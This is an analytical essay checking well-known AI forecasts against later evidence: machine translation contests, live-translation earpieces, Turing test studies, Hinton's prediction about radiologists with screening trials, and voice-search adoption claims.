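The 2025 contest was larger and deliberately harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for human translations in 15 language pairs. For most pairs, judges marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The human translation was in the top group for six pairs and alone at the top for five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in ten. The table gives some of the scores.

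| Languages | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The translators were professionals, but nobody had checked their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would, so a carefully checked human translation might have scored higher.

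Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and little training data, which probably explains why people still led in those languages, though it can't explain why they led in Japanese. In Egyptian Arabic, the systems often slipped into standard written Arabic. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, the best system scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable, and the systems often wrote Swahili instead. The Maasai judges also hardly agreed with one another, so the judging may be part of the problem.

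Even professional judges are inconsistent. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that judges had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten trained annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. With that much variation, an average of 100 independent scores is still uncertain by about 1.6 points, so narrow leads like the one in Egyptian Arabic deserve caution.

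Speech was the hardest type of text to translate in 2025, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Fiction got the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that machines can translate novels, because the English story was by an amateur and judges who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that is correct but flat.

In 2026 human translators did better. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who took part in that year's contest, recalculated its scores in *In the Blind* (2026). Human translation from scratch came first overall. Human correction of machine output came eighth if every passage counts equally and second if every document does. The two rankings differ because each spoken recording was a single passage, while a software document could have as many as 37.

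However, human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs examined. Three of those were English to Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had led the year before. None was English to Russian or Chinese, where machines had led. An overall ranking across different languages therefore doesn't contradict the machines' wins in 2025.

People's lead was widest on speech, where human translations from scratch scored 83.4 and the entry by Kanojia and colleagues, assembled from seven models' output, scored 69.2. The gap was under four points on everything else. Much of the gap on speech came from the weaker models. The entry scored 80.1 on recordings for which it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though this was not the same set of recordings as for the other two scores.

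The ranking changes again when the judge is a machine. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked the same contest's systems without seeing any human scores. It put human corrections of machine output first, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3, possibly because it favours translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, and penalises a translator's freer choices.

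### An interpreter in the ear

Alec Ross, a former innovation adviser to Hillary Clinton at the US State Department, made the best-known translation forecast of the period in the Wall Street Journal in January 2016. He wrote that in ten years "a small earpiece will whisper" a translation into the wearer's own language "nearly simultaneously" with the foreign speech. *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?* (2016), a blog post, quoted the sentence and answered "No way", giving as one of four reasons that people had been predicting this for over half a century. The Independent's *Language barriers may be consigned to history by earpiece gadget* gave the deadline as 2025, but ten years from Ross's article is January 2026.

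The Pilot, a crude earpiece that translated conversations, was already in use by 2019, but Taipei Times (2019) reported that both speakers had to wear one and that people were reluctant to share earphones with a stranger.

Apple added live translation to its AirPods in September 2025. It first supported English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and added Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Italian later that year. In December 2025 Google began testing live translation in more than 70 languages that works with any headphones. Only the listener needs to wear the earbuds or headphones.

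Ross's main forecast therefore came true about four months before its deadline. It is less clear whether the translation is "nearly simultaneous". In November 2025 Google's researchers described a system that translates speech between English and five other languages with a delay of about two seconds. Human simultaneous interpreters also run a few seconds behind, so the phrase is fair by that standard. However, the two-second figure is Google's own, and outside tests in noisy streets, with people interrupting each other, would be better evidence of how well such earpieces work.

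Ross was less successful with the details. *Using Technology to Master the Tower of Babel* (2016) repeats his claim that the lag would be the speed of sound. Sound crosses a dinner table in a few thousandths of a second, and no interpreter can be that quick, because the verb in a German sentence may come at the end. He also expected the voice in the earpiece to sound like the person speaking, according to Electronic Design's *Machine translators poised to climb Tower of Babel* (2016). Google's system, which has a two-second lag, does that.

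His most ambitious prediction was a dinner party where eight people speak eight languages and each guest hears only their own. That is wrong if the guests talk over one another like the friends in the dinner-party recordings, because the best recognition systems still could not handle that overlapping speech in 2025. The article's headline said the language barrier was about to fall. It more or less has for a traveller checking into a hotel in Paris, but not for a speaker of Maasai.

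### Five minutes with a stranger

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a side-by-side test of conversation called the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Some people later took that remark to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. In June 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 10 of 30 judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

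A stricter standard is that judges do no better than chance at picking out the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) applied this standard to several programs, with students in San Diego and online workers as judges. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56% with the same instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 21% without those instructions, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23%.

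ELIZA's score shows that a 30% pass mark is low. Judges who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have chosen it as the human half the time, but they chose it 73% of the time, so it evidently fitted their idea of how a person chats better than the people did. Without the persona, it was chosen only 36% of the time, so the test measured how well it played a role that someone had assigned it.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided three. Their score, the right answers minus the wrong ones divided by the number of games, was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The model passed, but a small sample makes passing easier, as it does with Microsoft's definition of parity. With 36 games, the judges' true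 score could plausibly be as high as 0.36.

The judges also recorded their opinion at several points during each game. Of the 178 opinions, 37% were right, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. By the end of the games, far fewer judges were undecided, but nearly as many were wrong as right. More conversation seems to have made the judges more willing to decide, but not much more accurate.

### Kurzweil's date and Kapor's terms

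Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google in 2012, has long predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. He repeated the prediction at the South by Southwest festival in March 2017, specifying a "valid" test. Under the five-minute, three-way rules, GPT-4.5 passed about four years sooner than he expected. It met Turing's own condition and the stricter one of fooling judges at least half the time.

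Kurzweil has also bet on the date, under much harder terms. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. The terms call for three judges, one computer and three human "foils". Each judge interviews each of the four for two hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

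The bet is not due until the end of 2029, and a five-minute chat with a student is poor evidence of how it will end. In two hours, a judge can ask about something the candidate said an hour earlier, or teach it a new game and see how it plays. A program can answer every message plausibly and still contradict itself over that time, just as a translation can read well sentence by sentence and still be inconsistent across a whole article. The human foils are also trying to be recognised as human, and Kapor's judges may know much more about chatbots than a student does. On the other hand, systems have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, and Kurzweil still has three years.

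### Twenty minutes, and common sense

In September 2016 Amazon set a goal between those two lengths. Its Alexa Prize invited university teams to build a "socialbot" that could talk with people coherently and engagingly about popular topics for 20 minutes. The winning university would get an extra $1 million if its bot met that goal. A socialbot has no task to finish, as a customer-service bot does, so the only measure of its success is whether people want to keep talking to it.

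The first winner, from the University of Washington in November 2017, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds per conversation in the final, about half the 20-minute target, and was rated 3.17 out of 5. The target can't be judged as a forecast because Amazon never said when it expected a bot to reach it. Current chatbots can easily keep to a subject for 20 minutes, but whether they do so "engagingly" depends on the listener.

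In May 2015 the Guardian reported Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that computers would have something like common sense within a decade, a period that ended in May 2025. He also thought Google was close to programs capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation.

Hinton's forecast about conversation came true a year before its deadline. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a spoken version of GPT-4o that answered in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as people do, and could handle interruptions. Many listeners found its manner flirtatious, which Hinton had also predicted. He was too optimistic only in thinking that Google was already close in 2015.

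Hinton's prediction about common sense is harder to score because he named no test. The obvious one, the Winograd schemas, had turned out to be passable without common sense, and the Turing test doesn't help much either, since judges in the study by Jones and Bergen mostly made small talk. In the everyday sense of the term, Hinton was right, because by May 2025 a chatbot could explain why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase, suggest what to do about it, and deal sensibly with unscripted follow-up questions. But the same chatbots still sometimes made mistakes a child wouldn't make, so he was wrong if common sense also means never making such mistakes.

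## Radiology practice after Hinton's 2016 forecast

In the autumn of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten (quoted in The New Republic). The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year deadline in November 2026.

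Joshua Gans, an economist who attended, recalls that two other eminent AI researchers were on stage with Hinton and neither objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would do the diagnosing from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what software could do, but his advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would behave. The prediction could mean that software would beat radiologists at spotting one disease on one kind of image, or at reading whatever scan comes up next.

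*Predicting the Future* (Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016), published in the New England Journal of Medicine a few weeks before Hinton spoke, made a similar forecast. The two doctors wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" (doctors who examine tissue samples). They expected machines to become more accurate than people soon, and gave the timescale as "years, not decades". Their wording was more careful than Hinton's, since a profession can lose much of its work and still keep its members. They also warned that a model can look better than it is until somebody tests it on patients from a different population or period.

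### Pneumonia on a chest X-ray

The first famous test came a year later, when Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on SQuAD, and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on most of a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared the network with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 X-rays. The network's F1 score was 43.5%, and the radiologists averaged 38.7%. Andrew Ng, a senior member of the team, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs.

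Both scores are low because the correct answers were the radiologists' labels, and the radiologists often disagreed. Pneumonia is hard to identify from a picture alone. Doctors also consider symptoms and medical history, which neither side had in this test. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter recalls a radiologist in the 1980s who would call a faint smudge normal in one patient and pneumonia in another who was more likely to have AIDS. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, looked through the training pictures and found that many didn't match their labels, which a program had extracted from written reports.

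A more serious problem appeared when researchers tested such networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* that a network trained on X-rays from two American hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1.

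The network had probably learned partly to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and a network could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly. A program that only identified the hospital would have scored 0.86 on the combined X-rays, but it would have been useless to a doctor, who already knows where the X-ray was taken.

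Other single-disease results were stronger. *International Evaluation of an AI System for Breast Cancer Screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's software with six radiologists on 500 mammograms, and the software's AUC was 0.115 higher than the radiologists' average. Later systems from Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, were designed to detect cancers on CT scans taken without contrast dye. One found 31 pancreatic abnormalities that doctors had missed among 20,530 people. Another, for stomach cancer, significantly outperformed radiologists, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. But radiologists don't normally look for either cancer on such scans, so the human baseline was weak in both cases.

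Judged by controlled reading tests, Hinton's forecast came true for particular findings within the five years he gave. Sweden has produced the best evidence on whether software that outperforms radiologists in these tests also helps patients.

### A hundred thousand mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

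The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A screening method that misses more tumours should lead to more interval cancers, so the researchers had to follow the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the raw counts of interval cancers. The counts of cancers found at screening can be calculated from the other figures.

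| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, for example 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Screening with AI caught more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut the number of readings by 44%.

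The drop in interval cancers is less certain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but the plausible range runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have had no effect or even raised the rate slightly. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of the 76 extra cancers may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused symptoms. Screening finds some such tumours with or without AI, and each one raises the sensitivity.

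Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote in 2016 that algorithms could already replace the second radiologist who reads a mammogram, citing a 2008 trial of older software. According to Wachter, American clinics widely adopted such software after it was approved in the 1990s, but its accuracy fell sharply in everyday use. He blames doctors' fear of missing a cancer, which led them to order biopsies whenever the software flagged something. The MASAI trial supports the claim much better, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use the method. Obermeyer and Emanuel were therefore right about the second reader, but they made the claim too early.

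At least one radiologist read each mammogram in the trial, so the results don't show whether software can screen alone or how many cancers it would have missed without a radiologist.

### Whatever the scan shows

Screening suits software because it means checking every image for the same thing. A scan of someone with unexplained weight loss, however, could show any of hundreds of conditions, and most commercial tools detect only one. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a program found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, which its makers hadn't trained it on.

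The best evidence that software can read scans more generally came in September 2026, two months before Hinton's ten years were up. DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a system that reads abdominal CT scans. According to the paper, it learned from more than 400,000 scans and doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to label images for each disease. Earlier attempts had matched a whole scan to a whole report, which obscured small abnormalities. RADAR divides the abdomen into organs and matches each one to the part of the report that describes it.

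The Chinese technology site 新智元, in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), reports that RADAR, a system that reads abdominal CT scans, had an average AUC of 0.913 for 146 conditions. At eight other medical centres the average was about 0.895, a far smaller drop than the pneumonia networks showed, although the centres covered different sets of conditions. In a reading test, RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who beat it were senior. Software therefore probably reads abdominal CT better than the typical radiologist. But radiologists also read brain scans, chest X-rays and much else, and they compare each scan with older ones, sometimes of another type.

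General-purpose chatbots accept any picture, but they started out much less accurate. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025) describes a test of 50 difficult cases on which qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Singh reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model scored 51%.

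The same laboratory has since published a version with 200 cases, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The best models named the right condition almost as often as the radiologists, but the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer gets full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Under that rule, a confident answer raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller.

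Radiologists also did better than models on chest X-rays, an ordinary kind of image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists were more accurate than every system tested on a balanced set of questions. The result matters because hard cases are not representative of a radiologist's daily work, and a model could fail on them but handle ordinary ones well. Some of the systems answered without using the image, much as some early reading systems had found answers without really reading the question.

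Specialised products may do better. Axis Imaging News reports Harrison.ai's claim that its model scored 86.5 on part of the qualifying exam for British radiologists, where the average pass mark was 73.2. On an older version of the exam, a variant of the model passed only 24.3% of the papers. Hospitals are still introducing software that drafts complete reports. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 30 November 2026) gives new results for one such product, which reads CT scans and chest X-rays, but describes it as investigational.

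Knowable Magazine says Hinton was prescient because radiologists now have a "silicon-based colleague" that matches or exceeds them. That is fair for many single findings and perhaps for abdominal scans. For reading scans in general, the forecast was clearly wrong in 2021 and, on this evidence, still wrong in November 2026. By then, though, the gap between AI and radiologists was small enough that a different test could have changed that conclusion.

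### More radiologists, and still too few

An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Stempniak) reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses more AI than most hospitals, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to about 400. It also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the national supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over the next 30 years.

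Hospitals would like to hire more radiologists. A recruitment site counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs in May 2026. Some of those reflect ordinary turnover, so the 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days are a better sign of shortage. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, according to figures that Gans quotes. Another survey found an average of $571,000. Prices rose by more than a third over those ten years, so the real increase was closer to 10%, but pay would be expected to fall if the profession were dying.

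Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, though it had some logic. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so anyone who expected software to take over in 2026 had reason to stop recruiting well before then. If American hospitals had taken no new trainees from 2017 on, they would be missing the five groups that qualified between 2022 and 2026. At roughly a thousand trainees a year (the number of places reached a record 1,208 in 2025), the country would now be short of another 5,000 radiologists.

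The young radiologist who wrote The New Republic's article knew at least a few people who had picked other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Wachter reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, and that the number choosing the field nearly doubled by 2024. These predictions may have made the shortage slightly worse, although applicants also respond to pay and working hours, and foreign graduates can fill places that Americans leave empty.

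### Why the job survived

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to the figures Gans quotes. They also choose and supervise patients' scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Some carry out procedures, such as guiding an instrument to a tumour while watching it on a screen. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two fellow economists forecast that people would keep five roles in medical imaging for at least the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles, but so far radiologists have.

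Meanwhile there are more scans to read. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a rise of 25% in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. The population is older, more people have insurance, and cheaper scans encourage doctors to order more of them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If software cut reading time by 44%, as it cut readings in MASAI, and reading is a third of the job, the work per scan would fall to

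1 − 0.44 × 1/3 ≈ 0.85

of what it was. With 25% more scans, the total would be 0.85 × 1.25 ≈ 1.07, so hospitals would need 7% more radiologists. If software did all the reading, the total would be 0.67 × 1.25 ≈ 0.83, a cut of about a sixth. The calculation assumes that the rest of the work grows in step with the scans. It is also generous to the software, because most scans never had a second reader to replace.

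Few hospitals have saved that much. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, but clearance doesn't mean that hospitals use them. The New Republic's author had one rudimentary AI package on his workstation in 2024. Because most tools look for a single condition, a hospital that wants broad coverage has to buy dozens, at up to tens of thousands of dollars a year each. Developers need a separate approval for each condition, which Wachter says can cost more than $1 million, and Gans notes that they need another if they retrain the model.

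Payment rules and liability also favour human radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so even a hospital with perfect software would need a doctor to sign the report. Insurers worry about covering diagnosis without a doctor because a flaw in one program could harm far more patients than one careless radiologist could.

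There is a medical reason to keep both readers, too, since people and software make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of the small growths in a set of lung scans while radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

of the growths. In practice they would miss more, because a faint growth is hard for both. Radiologists also tend to defer to the computer. In one study, even experienced ones read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong suggestion from the software.

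Obermeyer and Emanuel forecast that software would displace much of radiologists' work in "years, not decades." This has happened in Swedish breast screening but not in the profession as a whole. The phrase doesn't give an exact deadline, but ten years is already a long time under that description, and even a generous reading could hardly extend it beyond 2036.

### Hinton's reply

Hinton answered his critics in the New York Times in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

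The claim that Hinton meant image analysis is believable. A specialist in image recognition might naturally say "do better than radiologists" when talking about pictures, and in 2017 he told the New Yorker that radiologists would move from perceptual work to more cognitive work. But his advice in Toronto was to stop training radiologists, which doesn't follow if only image reading was going to change, because radiologists do other work too. He also compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, a comparison that fits poorly with the idea that they were about to get more interesting work.

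In June 2026, Hinton explained why he had confused a radiologist's job with interpreting scans. Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) quotes him as saying that he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He also admitted that he had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans.

Hinton told an interviewer in July 2025 that his timing was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Conservatism can explain only part of the delay. Two months later, the best general-purpose model scored 30% on cases where radiologists scored 83%, so such models were not yet accurate enough to replace them. Breast-screening software was ready sooner, but the MASAI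 trial took nearly five years from the first patient to the final results, mostly because interval cancers take two years to appear. After the 1990s software, doctors had good reason to be careful and wait for that evidence.

Hinton was right that image reading would shift toward software. MASAI showed that software can safely take over a large part of it in one kind of screening, and RADAR suggests that much more will follow. He also implied that radiology employment would shrink, but so far it has grown. When asked in 2026 whether there would eventually be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know.

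Hinton's newer forecasts give different dates. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, or 2033 to 2038. Multiplying his original five years by three gives about 2031, although he told the interviewer not to take the number literally. In July 2025, he said he had expected AI to be interpreting most medical images, with radiologists "just checking up on them". This version is the easiest to test, because hospitals could count how many of their reports began as a machine's draft.

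## Voice search, chatbots and other forecasts of use

Hinton's main mistake in his forecast about radiologists was to infer what hospitals would do from what software could do. Forecasters usually reasoned the same way about voice search and chatbots, assuming that people would talk to computers once computers understood speech well enough. Checking these forecasts requires usage figures, and the companies that have them publish few.

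### Half of all searches

In September 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a meeting in San Francisco that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images". One in ten Baidu queries already came by voice (VentureBeat, 2014). Ng thought speech and pictures were more natural than text, and that photographing a handbag could identify it faster than typing a series of descriptions. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made the same forecast that year (China Internet Watch, 2014). Its finance chief gave Fortune (2014) examples such as photographing somebody's dress in a shopping centre or asking aloud where a film was showing.

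A reason for the forecast was that many Chinese people were going online for the first time, on phones, and had never got used to typing searches. Ng gave this reason in an interview with the magazine Fast Company, quoted in Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019), and added the condition that progress would continue "at its current rate".

That condition doesn't lead to 50%. Adviso, a Canadian marketing agency, says that voice had taken two years to reach 10% of Baidu's searches, which is five percentage points a year. Another five years at that pace would have brought it to

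10 + 5 × 5 = 35%

and pictures, then a much smaller share than voice, would have had to supply the other 15 points. Ng must have expected growth to speed up, presumably as recognition improved.

### How comScore got the credit

Marketers came to know the prediction as "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020", and they usually credited it to comScore, an American company that measures internet audiences. SISTRIX, which makes software for search marketing, traced the figure to Ng, whom the investor Mary Meeker had quoted in a widely read report on internet trends. By November 2016 someone at a conference had tweeted the new wording and credited it to comScore, and the marketing agency Edit reproduced the tweet. The trade site ITPro and the polling company YouGov then repeated the credit.

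In January 2020 a search consultant, Brodie Clark, asked comScore about it. The company replied that it had never published the prediction and that the source was Ng. A speaker may have shown the number on a slide with comScore's name, since the tweet came from a talk. Clark said that when he asked what comScore had done to correct the mistake, it answered that it explained "whenever anyone asks".

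As the forecast was repeated, it dropped image searches and its deadline was extended by up to a year. It was also applied to every search engine in the world instead of just Baidu, although Ng's reasons were mostly about China. Some people in the industry objected. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing* called voice search "incredibly over-hyped" while the 50% figure was still circulating.

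### What Chinese searchers did

Ng's own forecast was for September 2019. In June 2019 CNNIC, which keeps China's official internet statistics, telephoned 1,500 search engine users. CNNIC's *2019年中国网民搜索引擎使用情况研究报告* (2019) reports that 96.6% of those who searched on a phone typed their searches, 40.6% used pictures and 26.6% used voice. Baidu reached 87% of phone searchers, so this is close to a survey of Baidu's own users.

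These are shares of people, and Ng's forecast was about shares of queries. Somebody who used voice once in six months counts the same as somebody who used nothing else. But the survey does limit what the share of queries could have been. Suppose that everybody searched equally often, and that nobody used both voice and pictures. Then 67.2% of people used one or the other, and to produce half of all queries they would have had to search that way

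0.5 / 0.672 ≈ 74%

of the time, although nearly all of them also typed. If instead every voice user was also a picture user, only 40.6% of people used either, and half of all queries would be out of reach even if those people never typed. Heavy users could loosen these limits a little. Searches on computers, which 65% of search users also made, would tighten them, because people rarely speak to a desktop.

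Baidu could have settled the matter exactly, but its results for the period give the number of queries to its voice assistant, DuerOS, rather than a share of searches. DuerOS handled more than 4.2 billion voice queries in September 2019, more than four times as many as a year before, according to Baidu. By December the figure was 5.0 billion, of which 2.3 billion came from the company's own speakers and other devices (Baidu (2020)). These queries can include requests to play a song, and a share can't be calculated from them without the total number of searches. Baidu would have had every reason to announce it if its chief executive's forecast had come true, but it reported the assistant's growth instead.

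The original forecast was wrong, probably by a wide margin. Baidu received far fewer picture queries than voice queries in 2014, but by 2019 more people in the survey had searched with pictures than with voice.

### What Google counted

The best-known figure for the popular version came from Google, which announced in May 2016 that voice accounted for over 20% of US searches in its Android app. Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* reported that Google's Eric Schmidt had already put voice at 25% of US searches on Android phones in 2010. The two figures may not cover quite the same searches, but they give no sign that voice's share was growing rapidly towards 50% between 2010 and 2016.

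The 20% also covered only one app on one kind of phone. TechRadar's *Google IO by the numbers* reports that phones accounted for just over half of Google's queries at the time. If people used voice for a fifth of searches on every phone and hardly at all on computers, voice would have accounted for about 10% of all queries. Even that figure would overstate voice search because, according to SISTRIX, Google counted commands such as "call Mum" or "set the alarm for six" as voice queries.

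Google gave no later figure before 2020, so the rest of the evidence comes from surveys. SISTRIX collected 26,720 answers about voice assistants in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in December 2017 and another 7,620 in November 2019. It concluded that use had not grown significantly. Adviso cites a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American phone users, in which 23% used voice searches or commands at least once a day and 40% never did. The claim that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020 was therefore wrong too.

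Some surveys from these years seem to support the forecast that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* cites one by the software company Adobe in which 48% of American adults used voice for general web searches. This means that about half of adults sometimes spoke a search, not that the forecast came true a year early. The same article suggests that voice made up about 13% of searches in 2019 but gives no source beyond "some estimations", so people who corrected the forecast sometimes passed on another unsourced number.

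Nobody outside the search companies can measure the exact share of searches made by voice, and even those companies would have to decide what counts as a search. For example, a smart speaker may answer a question about tomorrow's weather without using a search engine.

### One search in six

Voice and picture search has grown since then. In February 2026 Google said on its *Q4 earnings call* that nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, used voice or images. In May 2026 it wrote that more than one in six US searches used voice or images, and that image searches were growing by over 40% a month. These figures probably cover only AI Mode, because they appear in a list of findings about it.

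The share of Google searches made with images can be estimated roughly. Think with Google, the company's site for marketers, reports more than 25 billion queries a month for Lens, Google's tool for searching with a camera or an image, or more than 300 billion a year. Edit put Google's total at 2 trillion or more searches in 2016, which would make the share about 15%. The true share must be lower because the total has grown since then. Google's earnings remarks don't allow a better estimate because, as Gadget Hacks points out, they omit absolute numbers of queries.

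Ng's forecast still missed its deadline. If one in six is right for all American searches, Google was a third of the way to 50% by the spring of 2026, more than six years after that deadline. The forecast may still come true late, but a monthly growth rate of 40% can't last long, and extrapolating from it would repeat his mistake.

### Browsing without a screen

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, publishes ten predictions every autumn. Gartner (2016) forecast that "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen" by 2020, because speakers such as Amazon's Echo and Google Home let people use the web while driving, cooking or walking. SISTRIX found that the forecast's supporting source was a 2014 Google article about how teenagers used voice search, which included no figure for the share of people who used it.

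Scoring the forecast requires a definition of a browsing session without a screen. Asking a speaker for the time hardly counts as browsing, and a spoken search on a phone normally ends with a page of results on a screen. Nobody counted screenless sessions. But if 40% of American phone users never spoke to a device in 2018, it is very unlikely that 30% of browsing was screenless two years later. The forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. It also changed as it spread, and MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* replaced browsing sessions with searches.

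The more famous forecast from the same event was that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. It isn't in Gartner's press release, but CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* reports that the analyst Daryl Plummer said it on stage "somewhat tongue in cheek". TechCentral.ie used it as a headline, *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. Another Gartner analyst later repeated it as a plain forecast, according to CIO New Zealand's *Bots, AR and digital giants*.

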